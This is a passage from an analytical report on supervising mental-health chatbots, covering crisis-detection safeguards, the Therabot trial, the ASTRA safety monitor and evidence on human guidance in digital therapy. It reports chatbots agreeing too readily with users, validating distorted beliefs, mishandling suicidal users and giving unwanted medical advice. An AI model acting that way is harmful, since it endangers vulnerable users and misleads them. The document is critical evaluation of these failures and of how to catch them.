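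Another weakness of the standard is that, until the science of measuring alignment matures, a regulator could receive a well-organised argument with weak evidence at every step. Williams and colleagues concede that this science is far less mature than the physiology behind a blood-pressure monitor, and hope that an ambitious standard will encourage it to develop. They ask for evidence before and after launch, but would leave the choice of measures largely to the developer. A plausible explanation can supplement evidence about patients but cannot replace it, since many drugs with a convincing mechanism fail in trials.

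### What OpenAI publishes about users in crisis

OpenAI's figures show how much a safeguard for a general-purpose chatbot would have to handle. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap. OpenAI warns that such conversations are difficult to measure because they are rare, and that its estimates may change significantly.

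ChatGPT has grown since then. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. If the shares have stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 700,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. No plausible rule could give each of them a clinician who follows their conversations, so the opponents are right that the strictest form of supervision is impractical for these products.

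OpenAI reports that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. That is a large gain, and independent researchers have also found improvements. But if each response had a 1% chance of breaking the policy, independently of the others, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This is only a rough guide, because many failures would be minor and real ones probably cluster in difficult conversations.

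ChatGPT can also carry warnings from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes the system keeps for a limited time about earlier signs of danger. The company says that in its tests these updates improved safe responses across several conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. It does not give the starting rate, so the figure could describe a rise from 60% to 83% or from 30% to 42%. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but not the slower harms that worry Williams and colleagues.

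#### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a safeguard that does involve people. An adult user can name a friend or relative, who must accept the invitation within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send a notification, which mentions self-harm but leaves out what the user wrote. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

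The reviewers approve one consequential step and don't review the chatbot's replies, which is a sensible use of their limited time. OpenAI does not say whether the reviewers are licensed professionals. If the woman with the sleeping tablets had been using ChatGPT with a contact in place, and her message at 10.58 had triggered the system, her contact might have been told by midnight.

But she would have had to set it up beforehand. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When the producer asked about it, the voice chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature has had "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

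Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide believe others would be better off without them. The woman wrote almost exactly that about her sister, who might otherwise have been the obvious person to name. The feature may work better for people who have already come through a crisis. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups with people in suicide support groups, and they liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

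Other companies do less. Earkick, for example, lets users set up a panic button that calls someone they trust, and its chatbot encourages people to find a therapist if they get worse. The company's chief executive told The Independent that nobody would call the police if a user mentioned thoughts of self-harm.

### Whether automated safeguards have failed

Supporters of professional supervision reply that companies have already had the chance to rely on automated safeguards, and that young people were harmed. They can point to five lawsuits over teenage suicides and severe mental health crises in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, which families settled in January 2026. Holland & Knight call these settlements the first major resolutions of their kind. The families alleged that the chatbots had no clinical escalation protocols, did not verify users' ages and did not notify parents when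 children expressed an intention to harm themselves. They also alleged that design features encouraged emotional dependence.

The settlements are limited evidence because they do not establish that the allegations are true or that a chatbot caused a death. The families complained mostly that safeguards were missing, which does not show that good safeguards fail. The cases are a strong reason to make safeguards compulsory, but they leave open whether those safeguards must include a clinician.

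Tests of ChatGPT for Teens are more direct evidence, because OpenAI had advertised the safeguards being tested. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the product's launch in August 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but the parents' accounts received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made.

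Age checks failed as well. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A teenager who lies about their age when signing up may therefore never get the protections.

OpenAI disputes the findings about alerts. It told The Indian Express that linking accounts and activating alerts may take hours, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media says some of its accounts had been linked long enough but still produced no timely alerts. The group sponsored Adam's Law, so it has an interest in finding that chatbots need regulation, although the institute also takes money from the OpenAI Foundation.

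Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a parent who links accounts tonight because they are worried about their child may get no alert until tomorrow. The explanation also doesn't cover the missed referrals. OpenAI's logs would show when alerts became active for each test account, and independent auditors could examine such records once Adam's Law takes effect.

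## Whether supervising clinicians catch and correct harmful responses

When automated safeguards miss a teenager's talk of suicide, a person who also checks the conversation can help only if they notice it soon enough to act. Few studies have measured whether reviewers catch what the software missed, or how quickly. The most informative is the trial of Therabot, which Nicholas Jacobson and his colleagues built at Dartmouth College.

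### The Therabot trial

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to The Mental Elf's review of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, 106 were randomly assigned to the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. The trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to its registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*.

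After four weeks, average scores on the PHQ-9 depression scale had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, a difference of about 3.5 points. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the better-known figure, a 51% drop in depressive symptoms, but that includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot.

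In the best-known example of close supervision, staff reviewed every reply, but only after the participant had received it. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* (Hepburn) describes the reviewers as trained clinicians and researchers, so some of them may not have held a licence. This arrangement would therefore not meet a rule that a licensed professional must approve each message before delivery.

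Staff stepped in 28 times. Fifteen interventions were for safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 corrected something inappropriate that Therabot had written, such as medical advice. About 100 people used the chatbot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. That rate is low, but if each correction involved a different user, about one user in eight received a reply that needed correcting.

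The 13 corrections also include only the errors that staff noticed. A reply that kindly agrees with a distorted belief is harder to recognise as an error than medical advice is. A second team could estimate how many errors the first one missed by reading the same transcripts independently. If the second team found 10 errors, and the first team had caught 8 of them, that 80% catch rate would suggest a true total of about 16. This estimate would still be too low, because both teams would tend to miss the same subtle errors.

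The 15 safety interventions occurred even though the researchers had tried to exclude people who were actively suicidal. Screening at enrolment evidently did not remove the need for someone to respond later. When Therabot's software found signs of crisis, it displayed a flashing button that connected the user to emergency services or a crisis line. A member of staff then called or texted the user. Jacobson told Hepburn that the software sometimes reacted to people who talked about death but had no intention of acting on those thoughts.

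Therabot continued the conversation even if the user ignored the button and refused the call. Grow Therapy's coach instead pauses the conversation. Jacobson argues that cutting off someone in crisis could do serious harm, and he would rather they kept using a tool they were already willing to use. This seems reasonable if the chatbot handles crises well, but a chatbot that has just mishandled one may do so again. No trial has compared the two approaches.

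Dartmouth also reports the researchers' warning that without clinician oversight, generative AI can endanger people in a crisis. This may well be true, but the trial didn't test it, because staff supervised every Therabot user. The trial does show that people who read everything will find replies worth correcting, even when the developers have spent years on the chatbot and screened its users.

### Pilots with lighter monitoring

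Spring Health, a US mental health company, tried an arrangement that takes less clinician time. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot in which 125 adults used the company's chatbot. Software checked the conversations as they happened and alerted clinicians to possible danger. The clinicians did not read every conversation, but they reviewed each flagged transcript within two hours and decided whether to phone the participant.

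Ten participants (8%) set off one alert each. Five alerts were for possible self-harm, two for harm to others and three for harm from someone else. The clinicians decided that none of the alerts needed a call. By that standard every alert was a false alarm, which isn't surprising, because the company had deliberately made the software sensitive and had excluded anyone with thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. It had also excluded people with serious mental illness and people already in therapy.

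A clinician who reviews an alert promptly, and only once, may do so too early. Some of the self-harm alerts concerned risk factors such as feeling like a burden, which the clinicians distinguished from suicidal thoughts. The woman with the sleeping tablets wrote something very similar at 10.41, when she said her sister would have an easier life without her. A clinician who opened that alert at 10.45 might reasonably have decided not to phone, while one who opened it at 11.05 would also have read about the tablets. A system like this should therefore send a second alert if the conversation gets worse.

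The pilot is also weak evidence about missed crises, because the clinicians' reviews started from the software's alerts. Even if none of the 125 participants had an emergency, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for rare harms, the rate in similar people could be as high as 1 in 40 over two weeks.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a Romanian pilot that relied on users to report inappropriate chatbot conversations. University students could use the chatbot between four weekly group counselling sessions. Nineteen students started and 17 finished. They could share a conversation with their therapist or flag it as inappropriate, which would send it to the therapist for urgent review. Nobody flagged a conversation, and Tulbure and colleagues conclude that no inappropriate interactions occurred.

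That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 17 students had about 74 conversations and shared about 31 of them with their therapists. One student accounts for 26 of those 31, so the therapists received only about five of the other students' 48 conversations. For the conversations that weren't shared, the finding that nothing went wrong depends on the students' own judgement. The students also sent fewer than 700 messages. If the chatbot made correctable errors as rarely as Therabot, the most likely number of such errors in a pilot of that size would be zero.

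Two other studies report reassuring results without the numbers needed to judge them. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Limbic Care, an earlier product from the company behind Unpacked, which the NHS used alongside routine group therapy. Clinicians supervised its use and constantly monitored conversations for harmful responses, but the review does not say how many they found. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. It reports that clinicians confirmed the chatbot's automated safeguards had escalated appropriately, but this does not necessarily tell us whether the safeguards missed any crises.

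### Most studies had nobody watching

Olisaeloka and colleagues searched for every peer-reviewed study that described the safety measures of a generative chatbot built for mental health, and found 21, from 11 countries. Most developers had tried to make the software itself safer, usually by training it on selected conversations or giving it detailed instructions. Far fewer had arranged for anyone to monitor the chatbot once it was in use.

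People provided some form of oversight in seven of the 21 studies, by a generous count. Staff supervised every Therabot reply. Trained counsellors supervised the VCounselor chatbot in real time, and therapists fully controlled an augmented-reality tool for exposure therapy. Human moderators monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content for Clare and Emohaa. NHS clinicians provided some oversight of Limbic Care, and in the seventh study, researchers only stayed in contact with participants. Most of the remaining studies reported no human monitoring.

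Only two of the 21 studies formally tracked adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. The two were Therabot's trial and a trial of Woebot, whose software passes each message through several filters and does not show users unfiltered output. Woebot's researchers recorded four undesirable events, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm.

Therabot's staff had to intervene 28 times, while most other studies in the review reported nothing. It is more likely that Therabot's staff were checking for problems than that Therabot was more dangerous. A regulator should therefore be careful about comparing products by the number of incidents their makers report, because doing so would reward companies that don't check.

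The same problem affects one of the conclusions in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, that chatbots with several layers of protection, including human oversight, appeared to do consistently better than simpler ones. The review does describe real failures in simpler systems. HopeBot, which relied mainly on instructions to a general model, responded to simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance. But the studies differed in their users, software and methods of looking for harm, so the review can't separate the effect of human oversight from that of better engineering.

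### What it would take to measure the supervisor's contribution

The FDA's advisers suggested comparing autonomous devices with supervised ones, but no published trial appears to have compared different levels of supervision. Without one, a safe result in any of these studies has at least three possible explanations: the supervisors prevented harm, the software was already safe, or the participants were unlikely to come to harm anyway.

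The third explanation is a serious possibility because researchers often exclude the people most at risk. Five of the studies in the review excluded participants because of suicidal thoughts. Therabot's trial also excluded people with severe depression, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues, and Emohaa's excluded anyone in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Woebot's trial protocol (Woebot Health, 2023) excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had current suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. These exclusions are responsible for an experimental product, but they mean that researchers have mostly tested supervision on people who were less likely to need it.

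An unsupervised group would raise ethical problems, especially if it included people at higher risk. A safer approach is to test the supervisors directly. A company could write 50 conversations in which the chatbot makes a known mistake, mix them into the 2,000 real ones its clinicians are due to review, and count how many the clinicians catch. If they caught 35, their sensitivity would be 70%. The company could then check whether sensitivity was lower at the end of a shift, or for failures like the 10.41 reply. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictional weapons onto their X-ray screens. Testing clinicians this way would not show whether catching mistakes helps patients, but it would be inexpensive and put no user at risk. A regulator could reasonably require it of any company that relies on human review.

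### Attention and trust

Such a test would probably find lapses. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the 1940s, after British radar operators missed signals late in their watches. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small regular jumps and to respond when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that.

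The double jumps in Mackworth's test came every few minutes. At Therabot's rate of one correction per 2,000 replies, a reviewer who spent 15 seconds on each reply would read for more than eight hours, on average, between errors that needed correcting. But transcripts are more interesting than a dial, and the reviewer can stop, rest or reread a passage, while Mackworth's watchers had one chance to see each jump. Based on his results, a reviewer's attention will probably suffer, but we can't use them to predict how many bad replies a clinician would miss.

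Scult and colleagues at Grow Therapy go further and argue that having clinicians review every output may reduce safety. For that to happen, the review would have to displace a more effective safeguard. A company might put less work into its automated checks because it trusts its reviewers, or have clinicians spend hours reviewing breathing exercises when they could be answering alerts. Both are plausible, but staff in the Therabot trial did review everything, and they found 13 replies to correct. Reviewing everything is probably a poor use of clinicians' time at scale, but that doesn't mean it makes users less safe.

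Automation bias is a separate problem from fatigue, and may affect even an alert reviewer. A tired clinician might skim past the 10.41 reply, but a rested one might read it carefully, see that the software scored the conversation 96 out of 100 for safety, and decide that a sympathetic answer followed by a breathing exercise was probably fine.

Roca, Zangri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, consider automation bias a central concern when psychologists use AI. They suspect it is worse when a system displays numerical confidence scores or is labelled "evidence-based". Their article is an argument without measurements, and it describes their own product, Psypilot, as a model. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often clinicians defer to software when they review therapy chatbots.

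Their remedies are sensible but might not be enough. They would label the AI's output as a draft and require the clinician to confirm or edit anything with clinical consequences. But confirming takes one click, and a clinician who has clicked 300 times without finding a problem will probably click again. It would be better to hide the software's score until the clinician has recorded their own rating. The clinician would then have to form an opinion, and the company would get a record of how often the two ratings differ.

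### Automated monitors

In supervision by exception, software does most of the reading, which avoids the lapses in attention that boredom causes in human reviewers. Olisaeloka and colleagues favour it because they think it unlikely that anyone could review every interaction outside a trial. Under this approach, catching harm depends on how well the software detects it rather than on how well clinicians do.

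Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested ASTRA, a monitor they designed to work independently of the chatbot it watches. ASTRA uses a language model to check a whole conversation for each of eight problems, four in what the user wrote and four in what the AI wrote. Three licensed clinicians wrote 100 imaginary test conversations and made about half of the problems subtle. Two people labelled each conversation, and a third settled their disagreements on 49 of the 800 labels.

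The table gives the results for five of the eight problems. Specificity is the share of conversations without a given problem that ASTRA did not flag for it. The counts were calculated from the published rates.

| Problem | Conversations with the problem | Flagged by ASTRA | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has thoughts of self-harm | 21 | 21 | 100% | 100% |
| User has thoughts of harming others | 17 | 16 | 94% | 98% |
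| AI responds badly to self-harm | 23 | 17 | 74% | 100% |
| AI responds badly to thoughts of harming others | 15 | 14 | 93% | 99% |
| AI is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 25 | 17 | 68% | 99% |

ASTRA was much better at detecting a suicidal user than at detecting a bad response to one. It would probably have flagged the woman's conversation that evening, but it might not have detected the problem with the 10.41 reply. This matters less if a clinician reads every conversation in which the user seems to be at risk and can judge the replies. But there were 23 bad responses to self-harm and only 21 conversations in which the user expressed such thoughts, so at least two of the bad responses were in conversations that the clinician would not have read.

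These results are promising, but the test was fairly easy. The people who wrote the conversations knew the eight categories and wrote examples to fit them, while real users may be less clear. The people who labelled the conversations also used the same written definitions that ASTRA received. The test therefore measures whether ASTRA applies those definitions as people do, not whether it can find users who are in danger.

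The sample was also small. ASTRA raised no false alarms about self-harm in the 79 conversations without it, but the 95% confidence interval for its specificity goes down to 95%. A service with 1,000 such conversations a day could therefore get anywhere from no false alarms to 50 a day. If there were 50, clinicians would probably read the later ones much less carefully than the first few.

Halfway through, the researchers revised ASTRA's instructions to cover potential harm to minors, then tested it on the other 50 conversations. Its sensitivity to rude or inappropriate replies fell from 79% to 55%. This could easily be chance, because there were so few cases and each half used different conversations. But a small edit to a language model's instructions can change how it handles everything else, so a company should repeat the validation whenever it changes the monitor.

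The monitors' published scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. ASTRA's reference standard was agreement between people who read invented conversations. In the Spring Health pilot, the standard was a clinician's decision about whether to phone, and by that standard none of the ten alerts was correct. The figures for Limbic's detector and Grow Therapy's safety system, discussed earlier, come from other material still. To compare these products, a regulator would need to run all of them on the same real conversations, labeled by clinicians who work for none of the companies.

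Szoke and colleagues also tested ASTRA on finished conversations, although they want continuous, real-time monitoring. In the example, the version they tested could not have assessed the woman's complete conversation until after 11.04, when she had closed the app.

### Which harms a supervisor could catch in time

Deadlines for human review have varied widely between studies. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the French health company Alan requires a physician to rate each of its medical chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. Spring Health's clinicians had two hours to read an alert. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, staff checked for alarming replies two or three times a week.

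Under the first deadline, a physician would have seen the 10.41 reply by 10.56, two minutes before the woman mentioned the tablets. Under the second, the review could have waited until 12.41 that night, if the software had flagged the remark about her sister. Under the third, it could probably have waited until Thursday. All three deadlines can be reasonable, because the right one depends on how quickly a mistake can hurt someone. An inaccurate tip about nicotine gum, for example, can usually wait until Thursday.

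| Harm | How soon it can matter | Supervision that could catch it in time | Supervision likely to miss it or come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply that encourages suicide or self-harm | Seconds to minutes | Approval of drafts, or an automated check on drafts | Any review after delivery, except to limit further harm |
| A user who reveals that they are in danger | Minutes to hours | Alerts to someone on duty who can contact the user | Review the next day; random samples |
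| Wrong advice about medication or symptoms | Hours to days | Prompt review of every conversation, followed by a correction | A small random sample |
| Growing dependence, or constant agreement with the user | Weeks to months | Reading one user's conversations together, or samples across many users | Approval of one reply at a time |

The evidence is best for the third row, because Therabot's staff did correct medical advice after it was delivered. For the second row, the Therabot and Spring Health studies show that clinicians can respond to alerts within a study, but neither shows how many people in danger never triggered one. The fourth row has some support, because reading across many conversations is how Grow Therapy's reviewers found that the coach was too agreeable.

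The first row is the main argument for requiring approval before delivery, but it has the least evidence. Therabot's staff read replies after delivery, as do Alan's physicians. VCounselor's counsellors came closest to prior approval, supervising its replies in real time. Clinicians approving drafts would also have to read long runs of acceptable replies while a user waited for each one, the conditions most likely to produce inattention and automatic approval. An automated check on drafts would be much faster, but ASTRA missed about a quarter of bad AI replies to suicidal people, even with access to the whole conversation.

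## Whether human support improves results, and for which users

Besides catching danger, a person who helps users through treatment might help them recover faster or give up less often. The best evidence on this comes from an older technology, internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (internet CBT), which teaches CBT through a series of online lessons and exercises. Researchers have tested it with and without human help for about two decades.

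### What the guides did

Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, pooled individual patient records from most of the trials for depression. They counted a programme as guided if someone helped users with the content of the therapy, either live or by message. *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Depressive Disorders* lists email, chat and telephone as ways to do this. A guide might explain an exercise or comment on a completed worksheet. An unguided programme could still send automatic reminders and offer technical help, but nobody discussed the therapy with the user.

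The guides were students or graduates in clinical psychology in 14 trials, lay people with some training in six, and licensed psychologists or psychotherapists in only five.

Karyotaki and colleagues do not report how many minutes a week guides spent on each person, although the cost of guidance depends on it. At ten minutes a week, a programme of average length (nine weeks) would take an hour and a half of a guide's time per user. At the $72 an hour assumed earlier for a clinician, that would cost $108, compared with the $144 that Limbic can receive for a Medicare patient's first year.

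The guides' role was to help users. The lessons were fixed text, so the guides had no new machine-written replies to check. These trials can therefore show whether human support improves treatment, but they provide little evidence about whether a supervisor prevents harm.

### How much guidance helped

The analysis covered 8,107 people in 36 trials. Only five trials compared guided and unguided programmes directly. Most of the others compared one or the other with a waiting list or usual care, so Karyotaki and colleagues used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. PHQ-9 scores were 1.7 points lower with guided programmes than with usual care and 0.9 points lower with unguided ones, a difference of about 0.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.4).

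The direct trials alone are less conclusive. Karyotaki and colleagues estimate the advantage in those trials at 0.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. The evidence that guidance helps on average therefore depends partly on indirect comparisons, which can mislead if different trials recruited different kinds of people. The researchers checked for such differences and found no sign of them.

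An advantage of 0.8 points is small. With the two-point margin from the earlier example, unguided internet CBT would, on average, count as non-inferior. The advantage also faded to 0.1 points six months after people entered the trials and to zero at a year, although only eight trials followed people that long. Getting better a few months sooner is still worth something to someone with depression.

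The benefit of guidance also varied widely around the average. The more depressed people were at the start, the more guidance helped them. Karyotaki and colleagues illustrate this with four imaginary patients.

| Imaginary patient | PHQ-9 at the start | Points gained from guidance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single unemployed woman, 35 | 25 | 2.2 | 0.8 to 3.6 |
| Single employed woman, 41 | 14 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.7 |
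| Employed man with a partner, 55 | 10 | 0.2 | −0.7 to 1.2 |
| Man with a partner, neither employed, unemployed nor a student, 65 | 8 | −0.2 | −1.5 to 1.1 |

These patients differ in more than their scores, but severity affected the benefit of guidance more than anything else the researchers examined. The unguided programme would fail the two-point test for the first woman, though it would probably still help her more than usual care. A guide might make no difference for the last man. There is no evidence of a benefit for him, but his interval is wide enough that a benefit of one point remains possible.

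Response rates, the share of people whose symptoms at least halved, follow the same pattern. Among people who started with moderate depression, 46% responded with guidance and 39% without it. Among those who started with moderately severe depression, 55% responded with guidance and 40% without it. (The article gives this gap as 13 percentage points, but the rates it reports differ by 15.) If guidance caused the whole difference, a service would have to guide about 14 people with moderate depression, or about seven with moderately severe depression, for one more to respond.

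Reviews of other conditions also tend to favour support, but not consistently. *Providing Human Support for the Use of Digital Mental Health Interventions* gathered 45 results from 31 meta-analyses. Supported programmes did significantly better in 22, unsupported programmes did significantly better in four, and the other 19 showed no significant difference. Most of the anxiety results showed no difference. Counting significant results is crude, because a small analysis can easily miss a real effect. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* is more precise. It pooled 12 direct comparisons and found an advantage for guidance of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The 0.8-point difference for depression is smaller, at about a seventh of a standard deviation.

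### Whether guidance keeps people in treatment

Guidance seems to affect how much of a programme people finish more than whether they stay in the study. In the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, people completed on average 76% of the sessions in guided programmes and 54% in unguided ones, or about six and four sessions of a typical eight-session course. Study dropout differed less, at 25% with guidance and 29% without. These are averages across different trials, so guidance may not explain all of either gap.

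Finishing more sessions also doesn't mean that a user has recovered. Guided users did about 40% more of the programme but ended less than one point better off. Some unguided users may have stopped because they already felt well and others because the programme wasn't working, and a completion rate doesn't separate the two groups.

Dropout is a general weakness of digital treatment. Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders*, analysed 168 trials with 22,144 patients. Digital treatments worked better than waiting lists and other inactive controls for all eight disorders, but they had higher dropout rates than the control groups. Harrer and colleagues want better trials, especially of unguided programmes.

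### Why a person might make the difference

In *Supportive Accountability*, Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011) argue that human support helps because people keep using a programme when they expect to tell someone they trust what they did. A man who skips a lesson on Sunday can easily delete an automatic reminder, but if he knows that his coach will phone on Tuesday to ask how the exercise went, he may do it on Monday night.

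Under this theory, the coach must seem knowledgeable, trustworthy and well-meaning, and the two should agree in advance what the coach will ask about. The coach should ask whether the man did the exercise, which he can control, rather than whether he is less depressed, which he mostly can't. Monitoring can backfire if he feels controlled by it. Someone already highly motivated may need little support or none.

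If Mohr and colleagues are right, supervision that users never notice won't make them more likely to persist. A clinician who reads a sample of transcripts may catch a dangerous reply, but users can't feel accountable to someone they have never heard of. Grow Therapy's arrangement, in which the client's own therapist can read the conversations, comes closer to what the theory requires. A company that claims its supervisors make treatment more effective should be able to show that users know who the supervisors are and hear from them.

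The theory has less support than the finding it explains. *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?* describes a trial of telephone coaching based on the theory, in which people with a coach did not report feeling significantly more accountable than people without one. The trial could have missed a real difference because so many participants dropped out. The researchers also suggest that the website's weekly check-ins and human tone may have made everyone feel somewhat accountable. In *Application of the Supportive Accountability Model in Digital Health Interventions*, Kwok, Cheung and colleagues (2025) reviewed 36 studies of human support and found that they rarely explicitly addressed trust or the bond between coach and user, so most of the theory remains untested.

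### Whether guides need a clinical qualification

If human support works mainly through encouragement and accountability, the person giving it may not need a licence. *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes* (Leung, Pei and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 13 trials in which lay people, peers or research assistants guided users of digital programmes. Users with a non-clinician guide did slightly better than those with no guide, by 0.17 standard deviations. Three-quarters of the people in that comparison came from a single trial on giving up smoking, so the result is weaker evidence about depression or anxiety than it first seems.

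Three trials compared guidance from non-clinicians with guidance from clinicians. In one, on generalised anxiety, patients guided by a non-clinician finished with an average GAD-7 score of 6.0, compared with 5.6 for those guided by a clinician and 11.3 for people waiting for treatment. In another, on depression, 80% of patients in each group completed every lesson.

Leung and colleagues conclude that results do not depend on the guide's qualifications. They put the clinicians' advantage at 0.08 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.17. But that estimate comes from three trials with only about 240 people in these groups. A standard calculation for that number gives a much wider interval, roughly −0.17 to 0.33. The published interval is probably narrower because the trials happened to get nearly identical results. Clinicians could therefore be moderately better guides, though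 the evidence gives no particular reason to think so.

These trials measured symptoms and completion, but not whether a guide recognised that someone was in danger. They suggest that a trained lay coach could phone users about their exercises, with a clinician available when something worrying comes up. A licensing rule like Illinois's would need to be justified by safety or accountability to the public, because the evidence on symptoms does not support it.

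### Stepped care

In stepped care, people start with the least intensive treatment that suits them and move up if they don't improve. Someone with mild depression might begin with an online programme, then add a coach, and then see a therapist. Someone who is severely depressed or in danger would start at a higher step.

Karyotaki and colleagues' results fit this approach well. They suggest offering unguided programmes widely to people with mild symptoms and prioritising guidance for those who score above 9 on the PHQ-9. The FDA's advisers were similarly more comfortable with AI devices for mild depression. But the benefit of guidance grows gradually with severity, so the cut-off at 9 is convenient but doesn't mark where guidance starts to work.

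This could save many hours of guidance. Suppose 600 of a service's 1,000 users score below 10. Guiding everyone for an hour and a half would take 1,500 hours. If the service guided only the other 400 at first, and then 120 of the milder group who had not improved after a month, it would need 780 hours. However, those 120 people would wait a month for help they needed.

Stepping up also depends on noticing that someone isn't improving. People who are getting worse may stop filling in questionnaires, and a service that reacts only to bad scores will miss them. It should contact anyone who misses two questionnaires, just as it would someone whose score is rising.

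Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026), in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, apply stepped care to chatbots. They consider chatbots most suitable for low to moderate distress, with people involved when risk is high or problems are complex or long-standing. Their signs that a chatbot is no longer enough include growing distress despite repeated use, and growing reliance on it without improvement in daily life. These signs are sensible, but the article is an opinion piece and does not test them. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues also acknowledge that the next step may not be available, because many services have long waiting lists.

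Severity is also an imperfect guide to danger. Someone with a total score of 8 can still be thinking about suicide, so a tool might not need a coach for users with low scores, but it still needs a way to detect a crisis.

### Whether the results apply to AI

Human support might add less to a chatbot than it did to internet CBT. In those older programmes, only the guide could answer an unexpected question. A chatbot can do so at any hour, and can rewrite exercises to suit the user's circumstances. Therabot's users finished about 3.5 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the waiting list, close to the 3.3-point advantage of guided internet CBT and better than the 2.5 points of unguided programmes. This comparison is only suggestive, because the trials recruited different people and Therabot was closely supervised.

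There is also reason to expect human support to keep its value. The unguided programmes could already send automatic encouragement, so Karyotaki and colleagues measured the benefit a person added beyond automation. A chatbot's encouragement is much more convincing than a reminder email, but the user still knows that nobody will be disappointed if they don't come back. A chatbot that agrees too readily may even tell a tired user that skipping the exercise is fine.

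The comparison between fixed lessons and chatbots is weakest on safety. Clinicians could check every sentence of a fixed lesson in advance, but a chatbot can produce a harmful reply that nobody has seen before. The finding that mildly depressed people do about as well without a guide therefore can't justify leaving them alone with a chatbot. Regulators should decide separately how much support a user gets and how closely someone monitors the tool. A person with mild symptoms may not need a weekly call, but the tool still needs to alert someone if the conversation turns to suicide.

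The Romanian student pilot shows how hard it is to isolate the human contribution in a study of AI. Tulbure and colleagues report that anxiety fell by three points on the 21-point GAD-7 and few students dropped out. But everyone got both the chatbot and the group counselling, there was no comparison group, and students received €10 per session attended. The improvement could have come from the chatbot, the counselling or the passing of time, and the payments may have increased attendance.

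A better trial would randomly assign people to use the same chatbot alone, with a coach they know, or with a clinician who reads conversations but makes contact only in an emergency. Comparing the first two groups would show whether support improves results, and comparing the first and third would show whether supervision that users barely notice also does. All three groups would need the same emergency alerts.

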